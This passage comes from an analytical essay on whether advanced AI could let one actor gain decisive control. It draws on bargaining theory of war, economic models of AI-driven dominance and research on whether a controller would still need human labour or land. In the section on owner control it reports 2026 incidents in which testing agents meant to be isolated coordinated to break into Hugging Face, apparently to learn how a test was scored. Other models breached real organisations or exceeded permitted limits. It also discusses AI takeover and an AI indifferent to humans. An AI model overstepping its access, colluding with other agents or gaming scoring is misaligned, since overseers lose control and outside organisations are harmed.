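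Next year, however, the declining state could expect only 0.1 × 10 − 0.5 = 0.5 from a war. The rising state could then take 95 per cent of everything, because the remaining 5 per cent would be worth as much to the declining state as fighting. The most the rising state can offer beforehand is its whole share this year. The declining state would then get 1 now and 0.45 in present value from all later years, or 1.45 in total. It attacks now because that gives it 5.5.

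In this example, neither state has misjudged the other or wants war for its own sake. Fearon stresses that the declining state fears the peace it will have to accept once its rival is stronger, rather than a later attack. Similarly, people who felt sure that a controller would never harm them might still want to stop it from gaining control, because they would then have to accept whatever it offered.

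Powell (2006), in *War as a Commitment Problem*, traces several kinds of conflict to the same cause. Bargaining fails when power shifts by more in one period than the two sides would save by not fighting. If the two sides care enough about the future, they fight when Δ(1 − *d*) > *d*, where Δ is the rise in one side's chance of winning and *d* is the fraction of the prize that war destroys. If war destroys a fifth of the prize, a rise of more than 25 percentage points in one period is enough to cause war. If it destroys half, no rise is enough, because Δ would have to be greater than 1.

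A fast shift in power is also more likely to cause war than a slow one. If war destroys a fifth of the prize, a rise of 50 points in one step meets the condition for war, but ten steps of 5 points never do, because the rising state can offer the other state enough at each step to keep the peace. A sudden jump in AI capabilities would therefore be more dangerous than a slow climb to the same level. Powell also finds this mechanism in models of coups and civil wars, so it could apply to a government and a company in the same country.

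A concession can itself cause the shift. In Fearon's example, Finland refused in 1939 to give the Soviet Union some tiny islands that Stalin seems to have thought necessary to defend Leningrad. A main reason was that the Finns feared he would use the islands to press for more. The refusal led to a costly war that both sides had wanted to avoid. For the same reason, a government might hesitate to let a rival's AI run its power grid, even on generous terms.

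Historical evidence suggests that the commitment problem usually acts alongside other causes of war. In 1914 German leaders feared Russia's growing military power. A stronger Russia could have pushed harder in the Balkans without ever attacking Germany or Austria, and no one could have enforced a Russian promise of restraint. But Fearon doubts that this fear alone caused the war, since the Germans seem to have hoped at first that Russia would accept Austria's demands on Serbia. He thinks the fear made them more willing to risk war.

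*Rationalist Explanations for War* treats the advantage of striking first as a separate problem. Suppose that each of two states has an 80 per cent chance of winning if it attacks first and a 20 per cent chance if it waits, and that war would do each of them damage worth 15 per cent of what they are dividing. Each state then needs at least 65 per cent (80 minus 15) to refrain from attacking, and they can't both have it. Fearon considers such an extreme case unlikely. Even in July 1914, when European leaders greatly overrated the advantage of attacking, they did not think war was inevitable whatever they agreed, since they had been living in peace with the same weapons.

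*Will competition over advanced AI lead to war*, a LessWrong post, applies Fearon's theory to a race for superintelligence, meaning AI far more capable than any human. It argues that commitment problems in particular create a significant risk of war before one state builds superintelligence. The post calls this pre-emptive war, but Fearon's term for an attack meant to stop a rival from becoming stronger is preventive war. The distinction matters because making weapons less vulnerable to a surprise attack would reduce the risk of pre-emptive war but do little to reduce the risk of preventive war.

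The prediction holds only if the declining side sees the shift coming and can still do something about it. A government that underestimates a company's progress will not act in time, and one that understands it may have no means of stopping a rival abroad short of nuclear war. The model also assumes that the rising side will take all it can get. A would-be controller who sincerely meant to be generous would leave others less to fear, but they would need some way of knowing that it was sincere. Unless the controller can make a binding commitment while others can still enforce it, it has reason to hide its progress or to disarm the others before they act. In Fearon's model, any war comes in the first year, while the declining state still has a good chance of winning. After that, the state accepts its 5 per cent because it would get no more by fighting.

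## Whether one actor could gain and keep decisive control

In Fearon's example, the rising state's chance of winning a war jumps from 40 to 90 per cent in a year, for unspecified reasons. Premise 1 is that AI could cause a shift at least that large, and that the winner would stay ahead. People often support this premise with evidence for a weaker claim, such as that one company has the best AI system.

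### Leads, monopolies, dominance and decisive advantage

A company leads in AI if its best system is better than anyone else's. The leader can charge more than its rivals and be the first to use new abilities in its own work. It still has to obey the law, and it loses the lead as soon as someone else builds a better system.

A monopolist can raise prices but still needs customers, and a government can regulate it or break it up. A monopolist also may not have the best technology. For example, a company that owned the only data centres large enough for advanced AI could charge monopoly prices for running other companies' systems.

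In *Decisive Economic Advantage*, a study for the research organisation RAND, Sytsma (2026) models how AI could produce lasting economic dominance, meaning a lead in income that rivals can't close. The leader could outspend everyone else on research, factories and weapons, but Sytsma stresses that it still might not be able to coerce anyone. A country with a hundredth of the leader's income can deter an attack if it has nuclear missiles that the leader can't disable.

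A decisive strategic advantage would let one actor gain and keep decisive control. The term comes from the philosopher Nick Bostrom, who used it for a lead big enough for "complete world domination". In Bostrom's *Superintelligence*, an AI with this advantage could form a "singleton", a world with only one effective decision-maker at the top. The advantage depends on what others can do. EA Forum's *Decisive strategic advantage* points out that technology that would have been enough to conquer the world in the year 1000 might not be enough today. A holder could therefore lose the advantage if its rivals built better defences, even while its own technology kept improving.

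Readers discussed possible precedents under KatjaGrace's *Superintelligence 7* (2014), a post for an online reading group on Bostrom's book. One suggested the Spanish conquests of the Aztec and Inca empires, each by a few hundred men. Others replied that disease had helped the Spanish and that many local people had joined them, wrongly expecting to remain well placed afterwards. If so, the conquerors needed local cooperation only until they had won.

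The reader who brought up the Spanish conquests also suggested as an example the United States in 1945, when it alone had atomic bombs. But the Soviet Union had recently survived the loss of much of its territory, army and industry, so bombing a few cities might not have defeated it. Walker, in *Superintelligent takeover*, treats the advantage as real and attributes the American decision not to use it to "quintessentially human considerations". Nobody can now settle whether the advantage was decisive, and American leaders couldn't have been sure at the time either. A cautious actor might never use a decisive advantage, because it would have to risk a war to find out whether it had one.

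Even an enormous rise in productivity might not give one actor decisive control. If a project with a budget of a billion dollars became 1,000 times as productive, it would produce about a trillion dollars' worth of goods in a world economy of roughly 100 trillion. The AI researcher Paul Christiano noted in the same discussion that such a project would still be smaller than the world's armed forces. He thought governments were more likely to seize a dominant firm's assets than the firm was to seize everyone else's. He agreed with Bostrom that a very fast jump in abilities could be decisive, especially if it surprised most of the world.

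### How a lead could feed on itself

Past technological leads have worn away. A short article on the RAND study, also called *Decisive Economic Advantage*, gives the examples of Britain's industrial machinery and America's semiconductors. Sytsma's model shows what would have to be different with AI. It has a leading economy and a following one, both with AI that can replace human workers in every job, and it follows four gaps between them:

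- *x*, the gap in technology, is how much better the leader's AI is.
- *z*, the gap in deployment, is how much more of the leader's work AI does.
- *h*, the gap in hardware, covers chips, data centres and the power to run them.
- *k*, the gap in capital, covers other buildings and equipment.

Together they determine *y*, the gap in income. Sytsma measures each gap as the logarithm of a ratio, so 0 means the two sides are equal, 0.7 means the leader has about twice as much, and 4.6 means it has a hundred times as much.

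The leader begins with a head start in technology, deployment and hardware, which later fades. From then on, the gaps change each year according to three equations:

change in *x* = λ₁*x* + β × (the smaller of *z* and *h*)

change in *z* = λ₂*z* + ρ*x* − τ × (any amount by which *z* exceeds *h*)

change in *h* = λ₃*h* + μ*y*

The three λs are the rates at which each gap would grow or shrink by itself. They are normally negative because rivals copy and catch up. At −0.2, a gap shrinks by about a fifth a year. The other terms connect the gaps. People who use AI widely learn how to improve it (β), and better AI gets used more (ρ). A richer economy can spend more on hardware (μ), while a shortage of hardware limits deployment (τ).

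Capital affects how quickly a technical lead turns into income. Suppose the leader's technology and deployment make its human and artificial workforce twice as productive as the follower's. If investors respond at once, the leader is twice as rich. If they respond slowly, it is about 1.6 times as rich at first and approaches double as it builds more equipment. When hardware is plentiful, slow investment delays the income gap but cannot stop the technical lead from growing.

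The gaps close only if rivals' catching up outweighs the feedback between the gaps. Suppose hardware is plentiful, the gaps in technology and deployment are equal, and each would shrink by 20 per cent a year by itself. If each also adds 10 per cent of its size to the other every year, both still shrink, but at 30 per cent both grow, even though rivals are copying as fast as before. In general, the gaps grow if the product of the feedback rates, β × ρ, is greater than the product of the catch-up rates, λ₁ × λ₂. Sytsma calls this a development flywheel.

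A shortage of hardware can stop the flywheel or protect the leader. In one of Sytsma's illustrations, every gap would shrink by 15 per cent a year by itself, β is 0.2 and ρ is 0.4. With plentiful hardware, the lead would grow, because β × ρ = 0.08 is more than 0.15 × 0.15 = 0.0225. But hardware is scarce, so the outcome depends on μ, which measures how much of its extra income the leader spends on more hardware. The lead now grows only if β × μ is greater than λ₁ × (λ₃ − μ), where λ₁ and λ₃ are both 0.15. At μ = 0.05, the two sides are 0.01 and 0.015, so the lead slowly shrinks. At μ = 0.1, they are 0.02 and 0.0075, so it grows. Sytsma compares a μ of 0.1 to a wartime effort that puts a tenth of national output into AI hardware.

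If AI does AI research, λ₁ itself may be positive. A leader with better AI then improves it faster, so the technology gap grows faster as it widens. This is how the model represents an intelligence explosion. In Sytsma's equations, the two economies cannot converge in this case, however much the follower catches up in deployment or hardware.

### What the simulations found

Nobody has measured most of these quantities, so Sytsma drew them at random from wide ranges, such as 0 to 1 for β and ρ, and ran the model 4,000 times, each time for 20 simulated years. The runs covered head starts of 3, 6, 12 and 24 months, with fast and with slow investment. Sytsma counted how often the leader became at least 100 times as rich as the follower. At that point, a leader making the wartime effort would spend ten times the follower's entire output on hardware each year.

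| Head start | Investment | Gap closes | Gap grows but stays below 100-fold | Gap reaches 100-fold |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 3 months | Fast | 20.4% | 33.8% | 45.8% |
| 3 months | Slow | 23.6% | 37.6% | 38.8% |
| 24 months | Fast | 21.6% | 16.4% | 62.0% |
| 24 months | Slow | 20.2% | 21.4% | 58.4% |

Across all 4,000 runs, the gap reached 100-fold in 51 per cent, grew more slowly in 28 per cent and closed in 21 per cent. A longer head start made extreme gaps more common but hardly changed how often the gap closed. Sytsma counts every growing gap as a decisive economic advantage, so 79 per cent of the runs qualify. But in the runs where the gap grew more slowly, the leader was on average only about 30 per cent richer after 20 years, a smaller difference than exists between many countries that trade with each other today.

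Of the 2,024 runs that reached 100-fold, 1,942 had a positive λ₁. Reinvestment in scarce hardware accounted for another 80, and the flywheel alone accounted for two. Runs with an intelligence explosion took about ten years on average to reach 100-fold, and the others took longer.

These percentages depend on how Sytsma sampled λ₁, so they are not probabilities. Sytsma drew λ₁ evenly between −0.3 and 0.5, so about five-eighths of the runs, or 2,500, would have had an intelligence explosion from the start. More than three-quarters of those runs reached 100-fold, compared with only about 5 per cent of the remaining 1,500 or so. Someone who thinks an intelligence explosion is unlikely should therefore expect extreme dominance to be rare, even if the rest of the model is right.

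The upper limit for λ₁ is also partly guesswork. Sytsma started from an estimate that automated research would make AI software improve three to six times as fast, and took four as a middle value. Sytsma then assumed that half of this progress would matter to the wider economy and that rivals would be unable to copy a quarter of the speed-up. If they were unable to copy only a tenth, the limit would be about 0.2 instead of 0.5, and the lead would still grow, but much more slowly.

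Sytsma then tested whether the follower could prevent a 100-fold gap by acting once the leader was five times as rich. Under the "full-stack denial" policy, the follower restricts the leader's access to advanced chips and makes it harder for the leader to expand its hardware. Under "ecosystem containment", the follower tries to keep the leader's AI out of other countries' markets. The table gives the share of 100-fold gaps that each policy prevented within the 20 years.

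| Policy | With an intelligence explosion | Without one |
|---|---|---|
| Denial, weak | 3.0% | 30.1% |
| Denial, medium | 6.2% | 67.5% |
| Denial, strong | 11.5% | 92.8% |
| Containment, weak | 0.3% | 9.6% |
| Containment, medium | 0.6% | 14.5% |
| Containment, strong | 0.8% | 19.3% |

When there was an intelligence explosion, strong denial prevented about a quarter of the 100-fold gaps if the follower acted early, but 11.5 per cent if it acted at the five-fold mark. Sytsma concludes that acting early matters more than acting forcefully. This seems right for an intelligence explosion, but much less so without one, because strong denial then worked almost as well late as early and weak denial prevented fewer than a third of the extreme gaps. The second column also rests on only about 80 runs.

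Several assumptions make dominance easier in the model than it might be in reality. AI replaces human labour perfectly, so a shortage of people never slows the leader down. Sytsma also found that dominance was still possible in a version where people remain partly necessary, though its timing could change. The λs stay the same however large the gap becomes. If the follower could catch up faster when it had more to copy, the gap would eventually stop growing, though perhaps not for a very long time. The follower can't form new alliances, and the two economies don't trade goods.

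Because the model leaves out trade, it can't show whether a leader would still want anything from the follower. The leader in the model is also a whole economy, which may contain many companies, a government and millions of voters. A bloc could be 100 times as rich as its rival without any one person or organisation in it having decisive control.

### How long leads last at present

The best evidence on how fast AI technology spreads comes from open-weight models, which anyone can download and run. Epoch AI, a research institute, found that the best open-weight models had trailed the best closed models by an average of four months since January 2026. Mozilla, which campaigns for open models, used a different method and estimated the gap at 4.4 months, according to Tom's Hardware's *China's open-weight AI models are now just 4 months behind*.

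Sebastian Raschka, an engineer, measured how far each open model lagged behind closed models by finding the earliest closed model that had scored at least as well. HeadTopics' *中国企業主導のオープンソースAI、プロプライエタリ型と性能差は？*, a Japanese report on the project, gives figures up to December 2026. Most lags were between two and six months. Llama 3.1 405B was 71 days behind in 2024, DeepSeek-R1 was 130 days behind in January 2025, and Kimi K3.1 Pro was 64 days behind in late 2026. On 3 December 2026, the best closed model, Anthropic's Claude Fable 5.2, scored 368 and the best open model scored 337.

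Open models nearly caught up with closed models, then fell further behind. Business Standard's *Open models match closed AI, but deployment remains real hurdle* reports that, by Mozilla's figures, closed models led by 8 percentage points in January 2024 and by almost nothing in February 2025. Their lead then grew to 3.3 points as they became better at reasoning.

The lag may also be longer for the abilities that matter most in a conflict. The UK's AI Security Institute estimated in July 2026 that open models were four to seven months behind in hacking, down from six to ten months for most of 2025 (The Decoder, *Open-weight models now match frontier cyber performance from just four months ago*).

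No company has kept the lead in everything. Kimi K3, from the Chinese company Moonshot AI, topped a widely followed coding leaderboard in July 2026, the first Chinese model to do so, according to NDTV's *Chinese AI Is Catching Up To The US Faster Than Before*. Its successor, Kimi K3.1 Pro, beat OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra on a test of financial research, as PYMNTS's *Open Models Crowd the Top as Kimi and Mistral Match the Frontier* reports. In early September 2026, OpenAI and Anthropic were tied on the index of the testing company Artificial Analysis, and by the end of the month Anthropic led.

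This is strong evidence against a lasting lead in technology so far. It is weaker evidence against economic dominance, because a rival that can download the leader's technology a few months late may still lack the hardware to use it across an economy. In Sytsma's terms, *x* could be small while *h* is large. Tom's Hardware reports that Mozilla's recommended set-up for Kimi K3 needs at least 64 specialised chips. The best open model that fits on a single chip scored 23 points below the leading model on Artificial Analysis's index.

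The public record may also understate the leaders' advantage. Raschka's comparison uses only closed models that the public can use, so it misses anything a laboratory withholds. Axios reported in *OpenAI to limit access to Astra's most powerful cyber tools* that OpenAI said in September 2026 it would give only a small group of testers access to the full hacking abilities of GPT-6 Astra. Restricting the strongest systems for safety also makes them harder for rivals to study and copy.

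AI research is also becoming more automated. Anthropic estimated in a September 2026 post that its model Claude had led 26 per cent of the company's AI research and development in August, up from less than 1 per cent in February. People still supervised this work, and Anthropic used its own models to make the estimate. λ₁ is positive only if automation widens the leader's distance from its rivals, which the figure doesn't show. That distance may not widen if rivals automate their research at the same pace.

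But if progress sped up, a short lag could matter much more. Sytsma cites an estimate that software improvements now have the same effect as doubling AI's computing power about every six months. At that rate, a four-month lead gives an actor about 1.6 times as much effective computing power as its rivals. If the doubling time fell to one month, as it might with automated research, the same lead would give it 16 times as much. Today's lags are therefore somewhat reassuring if progress is slow, but much less so if there is an intelligence explosion, unless rivals also learn to copy faster.

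### Who the single actor would be

*AGI and World Government* (2026), a note on unfinished work from the research organisation Forethought, describes how an AI project could end up ruling the world. In its scenario, the project's governing board decides whose instructions its AGI will follow. The AGI soon leads to far more capable systems, which the project uses to automate nearly the whole economy, build its own army, disarm other countries without bloodshed and stop anyone else from developing comparable AI. The board could still choose to share power, but nobody could force it to. Forethought calls these abilities speculative and says the outcome depends on how fast AI improves and for how long, and on how far the project can manage without outsiders.

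Forethought considers a private company the least likely to get this far. The company's government starts with far more force, can watch what the company is doing, and can take it over when it becomes too powerful. Christiano's remark about seized assets is the same argument on a smaller scale. The argument holds only if the government understands what is happening in time. A government that takes over the company also becomes a candidate for decisive control.

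A leading state has no government above it, but Forethought suggests that its rivals could threaten war, or withhold essential parts for making chips, unless it gave them a copy of its AI. They could also try to sabotage the project. *Equilibrium Strategies on the Path to Artificial General Intelligence* (Root, 2026) models the United States and China as players in a prisoner's dilemma. Both would grow fastest if they cooperated, but if they play only once, each sabotages the other. Sabotage could keep either of them from gaining decisive control, but it would do both serious harm.

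In *The AGI Rideout Strategy for Reducing Strategic Risk and Promoting Stability*, Frelinger and Mueller (2026) warn that the belief that one state will win everything could drive an all-out race. They recommend making a country's AI industry more resilient, partly to deter attacks. If several countries did this, a leading state would find it harder to disable all their AI industries at once.

An international project would be better placed than a single state to gain decisive control, because it would have more military power than any one country, fewer enemies and perhaps the whole supply chain for chips. But Forethought favours such a project partly because its members could oppose any government that became authoritarian. If members can block one another, the coalition is less of a single actor, and its members would still have to bargain among themselves.

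A small faction could take control of any of these without building anything or defeating a foreign rival. Forethought warns that a company's chief executive might outwit the board, make a deal with it or simply ignore it once the AI was powerful enough. The faction would need the AI to follow its instructions instead of the organisation's, and enough insiders to go along with it or fail to notice.

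### Whether the owner would control its own AI

All of these routes depend on the AI doing what its owner wants. Sytsma's model also assumes this, since it leaves out misuse, alignment failures and loss of control. Events in 2026 give reasons to doubt that owning an AI is enough to control it.

In July, OpenAI's agents (AI systems that carry out tasks by themselves) broke into the computers of Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models, during a test of their hacking skills. METR, an organisation that evaluates AI systems, investigated the case in *Brief independent investigation of agents' behavior, reasoning and collaboration...* (August 2026). About 1,200 agents that OpenAI had meant to isolate from one another exchanged more than 70,000 messages and files, and about 700 of them joined the attack. The attack seems to have been mainly an attempt to find out how the test was scored. Hugging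 Face disclosed the attack on 16 July. OpenAI worked out four days later that its own agents were probably responsible, according to its *OpenAI-Hugging Face Incident Technical Report* (August 2026).

Anthropic was also affected. In July, it disclosed that its models had broken into three real organisations during badly configured tests, as Anadolu Agency reported in *Claude models breached 3 organizations during cybersecurity tests*. In September, Reuters reported in *OpenAI shelves new AI model after internal safety tests* that OpenAI had dropped the planned release of GPT-6.1 Astra. In OpenAI's own tests, the model had not reliably kept to what it was allowed to do.

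These failures happened during development and testing, and the companies could still stop the systems once they knew what was going on. They are evidence that a company can own the most capable AI in the world without fully controlling what it does, though not that AI could seize power and hold it. If the problem remained as systems grew more powerful, the company could lose its advantage to its own AI. What happened to everyone, including the company, would then depend on how the AI treated them.

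An owner that takes the problem seriously may lose time to its competitors. OpenAI paused part of its training for two weeks in August 2026, according to Axios in *OpenAI to rewrite its safety rules post-Hugging Face*. A pause that long would use up about an eighth of a four-month lead. During an intelligence explosion, the same pause would set a leader back much further, so the leader would be most tempted to skip the checks when its systems were changing fastest.

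## What other people's work is worth to an owner of AI labour

Suppose one actor gains lasting control of the most capable AI, and the AI obeys. According to Premise 3, this controller would no longer need other people's work. Ricardo's theory of trade seems to count against the premise, because someone who is faster at everything can still gain by trading with someone slower.

### The same trade with a much richer partner

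Suppose A becomes a thousand times as productive and B stays the same. In an hour, A can now make 12,000 units of food or 12,000 tools, while B can still make 1 unit of food or 3 tools. Each works ten hours, as before, and A still wants 30 tools. A still gives up one unit of food for every tool it makes, so if it made the 30 tools itself, it would produce 30 fewer units of food. If it buys them from B for 15 units of food, it gains 15 units, just as before, and B still gains 5.

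| | A's food without trade | A's food with trade | Gain | Gain as a share of all the food A could grow |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| A as before | 90 | 105 | 15 | 12.5% |
| A a thousand times as productive | 119,970 | 119,985 | 15 | 0.0125% |

The trade used to save A an hour and a quarter of work, but now it saves only four and a half seconds. If agreeing a price or checking the tools takes A longer than that, A is better off making the tools itself. Comparative advantage still exists, but A would lose very little by not trading.

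A richer A might want many more tools, but B can't make more than 30 in ten hours. Even if B gave A all 30, A would gain only a four-thousandth of its output. If A wanted 30,000 tools and bought them from a thousand people like B, it could gain an eighth of its output. So the gain is negligible only if AI produces far more than everyone else together could, and that would take a lot of AI workers.

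### When workers can be copied

In the example, making tools reduces A's harvest because it takes time away from farming. But the owner of an AI worker can run another copy of it, given enough hardware, energy and space. Suppose A already has as many workers on its land as the land can use. A new copy can then make the 30 tools without reducing the harvest, using only electricity and machine wear worth perhaps 2 food. A won't give B more than 2 food for the tools, and B would rather grow 10 food, so the trade ends even though B is as productive as before.

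The economic historian Gregory Clark made a similar point about horses. After the internal combustion engine arrived, there was always a wage at which every horse could have kept its job, but that wage was too low to cover the horse's feed. B is better off than the horses, but only as long as B has land to farm.

*We Won't be Missed* (Restrepo, 2025) models what would happen to wages across a whole economy if computing power kept growing and AGI could do every kind of work given enough of it. Restrepo separates bottleneck work, which must expand for the economy to keep growing, from supplementary work, which need not. Producing food and energy is probably bottleneck work. Crafts and hospitality may be supplementary, and Restrepo suggests that academic economics may be too. In the long run AI does every kind of bottleneck work, though people may work alongside it.

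If all work is bottleneck work, total output is eventually

*Y* = *m* × (*Q* + *H*).

A worker's wage is the computing power needed to replace that worker multiplied by the output that one more unit of computing power adds. Suppose one more unit adds 2 to output and it takes 50 units to replace a plumber. Each plumber then earns 100. In an economy with ten plumbers and 1,000 units of computing power, the plumbers receive a third of all income. If computing power grows to 1,000,000 units, each plumber still earns 100, but together they receive about 0.05 per cent of all income.

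People who do supplementary work that AI has not taken over earn less than it would cost to replace them. If they earned more, somebody would automate the work.

Restrepo also explains why comparative advantage doesn't reserve some bottleneck tasks for people. If AI did half of these tasks and people did the rest, output from the AI half would keep expanding, but the human half would stay fixed and limit growth. The economy grows faster if AI works on both halves. Ricardo's theory also doesn't require both partners to specialise. If one is much larger, it makes both goods, and its own costs set the price.

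Suppose the richer A, with its ten hours, wants 60,000 tools. It makes nearly all of them itself, giving up one food for each. In a competitive market B can trade at the same rate and get 30 food for 30 tools, twice as much as before. B now gets the whole surplus of 20, and A gains nothing by dealing with B. So a high wage is weak evidence that an employer would be worse off without the worker.

B gets that price only if buyers compete. Restrepo assumes competitive markets, in which workers receive the full value of what they add. A controller would be the only large buyer and could offer B just 11 food, since B would otherwise have 10. This gives the controller a reason to trade that competing owners would not have, but the controller would gain only 19 food out of 120,000.

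### What happens to wages

Restrepo's model also has the more cheerful result that workers as a group earn at least as much after AGI as before. If some of them could produce more than their current wages by moving to a zone without AGI and working in the old way, the economy's total output would rise if they moved. But a competitive economy already produces as much as it can, so their wages must be at least as high as what they would produce in the zone.

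Some workers can still lose income. If computing power is plentiful and firms automate each task as soon as they know how, pay in an occupation drops suddenly when AI takes over its last task. If computing power is scarce, the change is gradual and total wages rise throughout.

The proof assumes that computing power and human skill are the only scarce inputs. But a zone without AGI would also need land and energy, and would have to compete with AI for them. Restrepo answers that AGI would help expand the supply of both, and that even if it didn't, people's combined wages and rents would rise, because they own the land as well as their labour. This answer works only if people can keep what they own, and a controller may be able to take it.

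Other recent models also find that wages can rise while labour's share of the economy shrinks. *Resolving the automation paradox* (2026) estimates that more automation in the United States would raise average wages while reducing workers' share of income, though some workers could still lose. *Automation and Aging in General Equilibrium* (2026) finds the same pattern if AI can replace people fairly easily, but not too easily. If AI is a perfect substitute, output per worker still rises but wages fall. Premise 3 describes something close to perfect substitution.

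*Automation, Savings, and Breakaway to a Post-Labour Economy* (2026) looks at an economy approaching full automation. Jobs disappear, but the average income in the remaining jobs need not fall, because total pay and the number of jobs shrink at the same rate. The automated part of the economy may also stop relying on workers' savings to pay for new machines, in which case a controller would not need other people as investors either.

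### Work that might stay human

The models describe where an economy ends up, and it might take a long time to get there. *Moravec's Paradox and Restrepo's Model* (2025) puts the world's AI computing power in 2025 at about 10²² operations per second. Restrepo cites estimates that a human brain performs between 10¹⁶ and 10¹⁸. On those figures, the world's AI hardware matched between ten thousand and a million brains, while the world had eight billion people. The comparison probably makes people look more secure than they are, because an AI doesn't have to imitate a whole brain to do a job. But it shows why a controller might be short of computing power for years, and during that time it would have reason to pay people for work that freed some up.

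Physical work may be the last to be automated. Moravec's paradox is the observation that things people find easy, such as seeing, walking and handling objects, often take enormous computing power, while mathematics takes much less. *Moravec's Paradox and Restrepo's Model* changes Restrepo's model so that physical tasks take more computing power to automate. If essential physical tasks take enough, people go on doing them for a long time and keep some share of income. They keep it forever if computing power stops growing or if nobody can automate those tasks. A controller who still needed people to repair power lines would not satisfy premise 3, however good its AI was at research. It would need only people with those skills, though.

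Customers may also want a person to do the work. Restrepo doubts that this protects as many jobs as we might think. An AI therapist could be available at any hour, know its patient perfectly and never get tired. Few parents would refuse a sick child better treatment because it lacked a human touch. In such cases, AI can make up for the missing human touch with extra computing power.

This reply is weaker for live music, sport or a handmade present, where the buyer wants to know that a person did it, so a perfect copy would be a different product. But rich owners have time for only a limited number of concerts. If each of the 10,000 owners in *The benevolence of the butcher* employed a hundred musicians, cooks and companions, there would be a million jobs, or one for every 8,000 people alive. With so many people available for each job, the owners could also replace anyone who asked for too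 much.

### Why we don't trade with ants

People who doubt that a far more capable AI would trade with us sometimes say that we don't trade with ants. The AI researcher Katja Grace replied that ants could do plenty of work worth paying for, such as cleaning the insides of pipes, chasing pests off crops or finding leaks inside walls. She estimated that a million ants eat about three dollars' worth of sugar a day. For five dollars, they could probably clear the crumbs from a small cafeteria floor, which is cheaper than hiring a cleaner at 35 dollars an hour.

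In Grace's view, we don't hire ants because we can't tell them what we want or what we would pay, and they may be unable to remember a bargain. People can talk to an AI, so they would not face this obstacle. Even someone with no useful skills could offer to move out of the way, which might be cheaper for the stronger side than using force. Grace concedes, however, that ants can do things we can't, while AI may eventually be able to do everything that people do.

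A reader of Grace's essay listed four conditions for trading with ants: we must be able to talk to them, they must keep their bargains, they must be able to do useful tasks reliably, and we must have no technology that does those tasks with fewer resources. The reader thought the last condition would fail for people and a superintelligence, because some machine could do any human job with fewer resources than a human uses.

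Restrepo's model suggests a different answer. Benzell and Fradkin, in *Will Super-Intelligence's Opportunity Costs Save Human Labor?*, present it as a formal version of the case for trading with ants, since even a very capable AI has to give up one use of its computing power for another. The two sides count different costs. Hiring people who will live on their own land anyway costs the controller only their wages. But if the controller could put that land to other uses, it also has to count the food and land each person uses, and a machine is much more likely to be cheaper.

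*AI Rights for Human Safety* (Salib and Goldstein, 2026) makes the most developed case for trade. It proposes letting AIs with goals of their own make contracts and own property. Its example is a sale with the same payoffs as the yearly dealings between the strong and weak parties, where cheating a partner who keeps the deal brings 5 instead of 3. If a court can make the cheater pay damages, cheating brings only 2, so both sides do better by keeping the deal. Over the years, many small deals like this could create far more than either side could seize today.

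They point out that a single agreement not to fight would not work in the same way, because no court could hold a party to account after it had destroyed the other. They set aside AIs that could overpower humanity without risk, but think few AIs would be in that position, since comparative advantage may keep people useful long after AI surpasses them. They compare this to the small fish that swim safely into a predator's mouth to clean its teeth. The comparison is less reassuring if an AI can build tools to do the work it needs from people.

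Salib illustrates the point with an AI whose only goal is to find prime numbers. Each chip can either search for primes or control a robot that maintains the servers. If chips are scarce, the AI may prefer to have people do the maintenance in exchange for something it can produce with little effort, perhaps a new vaccine. Seth Herd objected that people would not keep this advantage for long, since the AI could have new workers built for any task. Salib granted that people could be doomed if covering the whole Earth with solar panels were the AI's cheapest way to get more power.

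When the controller is human, much of this proposal is already in place, because a person, company or state can own property and sign contracts. But no court could make the controller pay damages, so the payoff for cheating goes back up to 5.

### Buying land or taking it

Suppose B's land would yield 200 food if A farmed it. If A takes the land and drives B away, it gets 200 minus the cost of the seizure, but loses the 15 it was gaining from trading for B's tools. Taking the land is therefore better for A than trading if the seizure costs less than 185. If A would get the same gains every period but bear the cost of the seizure only once, that limit rises to 1,850 with a discount factor of 0.9.

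*agi and war*, a LessWrong post answering Garett Jones, argues that conquest is seldom profitable today because most of a country's wealth is its people. *Resolving the automation paradox* gives this some support, though the share of American national income paid to workers fell from 67.8 per cent in 1987 to 58.4 per cent in 2019.

According to the post, AGI would drive the value of human work down to the cost of running an AGI that could do the same job, so people would live on income from what they own. A conqueror could take their property without losing a trading partner, because it could fill the conquered country with copies of its own AI and trade with them. The post predicts political trouble well before this point, as automation upsets the balance of trade between countries.

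Iraq's invasion of Kuwait in 1990 is a partial precedent, since much of Kuwait's wealth was oil, which an invader could keep pumping without most of the population. But a coalition drove the Iraqis out within seven months. Taking property can provoke third parties to respond, and *agi and war* says little about them. Under premise 1, however, no coalition could force the controller out.

A could also rent the land. If B would accept 40 food for it, A keeps 160, and A does better by seizing the land only if that takes less than 40 food. So A can still have reason to trade peacefully even if B's work is worthless, but B can't expect more for the land than A would have to spend to seize it. Mohseni's model has the same limit, since the AI never concedes more than it would lose through conflict. If A's machines could remove B using only 1 food, B would get about 1 food in rent, which is little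 better for B than having the land seized.

Protecting its own property would give a single controller little reason to respect other people's, because it guards its property with its own machines and has no stronger party to fear. Many owners who can't defend themselves alone have a better reason for restraint. In episode 48 of the podcast AXRP (2026), Guive Assadi argues that AIs with property rights would come to rely on the property system. They would not rob or kill people, because that would undermine a system they valued highly, and each of them might fear being the next victim.

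In *But why would the AI kill us?*, written partly in reply to Grace, the AI safety researcher Nate Soares takes the property argument much further by considering an AI that is indifferent to people. He notes that the number of horses fell sharply after the car arrived, and that those that remain survive because some people like them. We keep cows because we don't yet know how to turn the same matter into something more useful. A capable enough AI could turn a person's atoms into a better trading partner, or into a machine that didn't need to be paid. It could also burn plants and animals for energy, or surround the sun with solar collectors and leave the Earth to freeze.

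A human controller would not do most of this, because humans need air, warmth and probably other living things. But the controller might still want other people's farmland, mines and power stations.

In reply to Soares, Paul Christiano guessed that killing everyone would increase an AI's resources by between one part in a trillion and one part in a billion, and that keeping the Earth fit for people might delay its expansion into space by about a month. Even a very slight wish for people to survive would outweigh gains this small. Soares replied that his post was only about an AI with no such wish.

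Christiano still thought that an AI takeover could well kill billions of people. He thought the most likely cause was a war between powerful AI systems, in which gaining a few days could decide the winner and any side that took care to protect human lives would risk losing. A controller that had already defeated its rivals would not be under this pressure, though it might have been before it defeated them.

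The example of A and B shows the same shrinkage. B's land is worth 200 food to A, which is about 13 times as much as the trade in tools but only a six-hundredth of what A can grow. A gains little by either robbing B or trading with B. This is less true of everyone's land combined. Christiano's fractions include the resources of space, which a controller could not reach at first. Until it could, other people's land and minerals might be the largest source of wealth it did not yet have.

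## Why a ruler without rivals might tax people instead of taking everything

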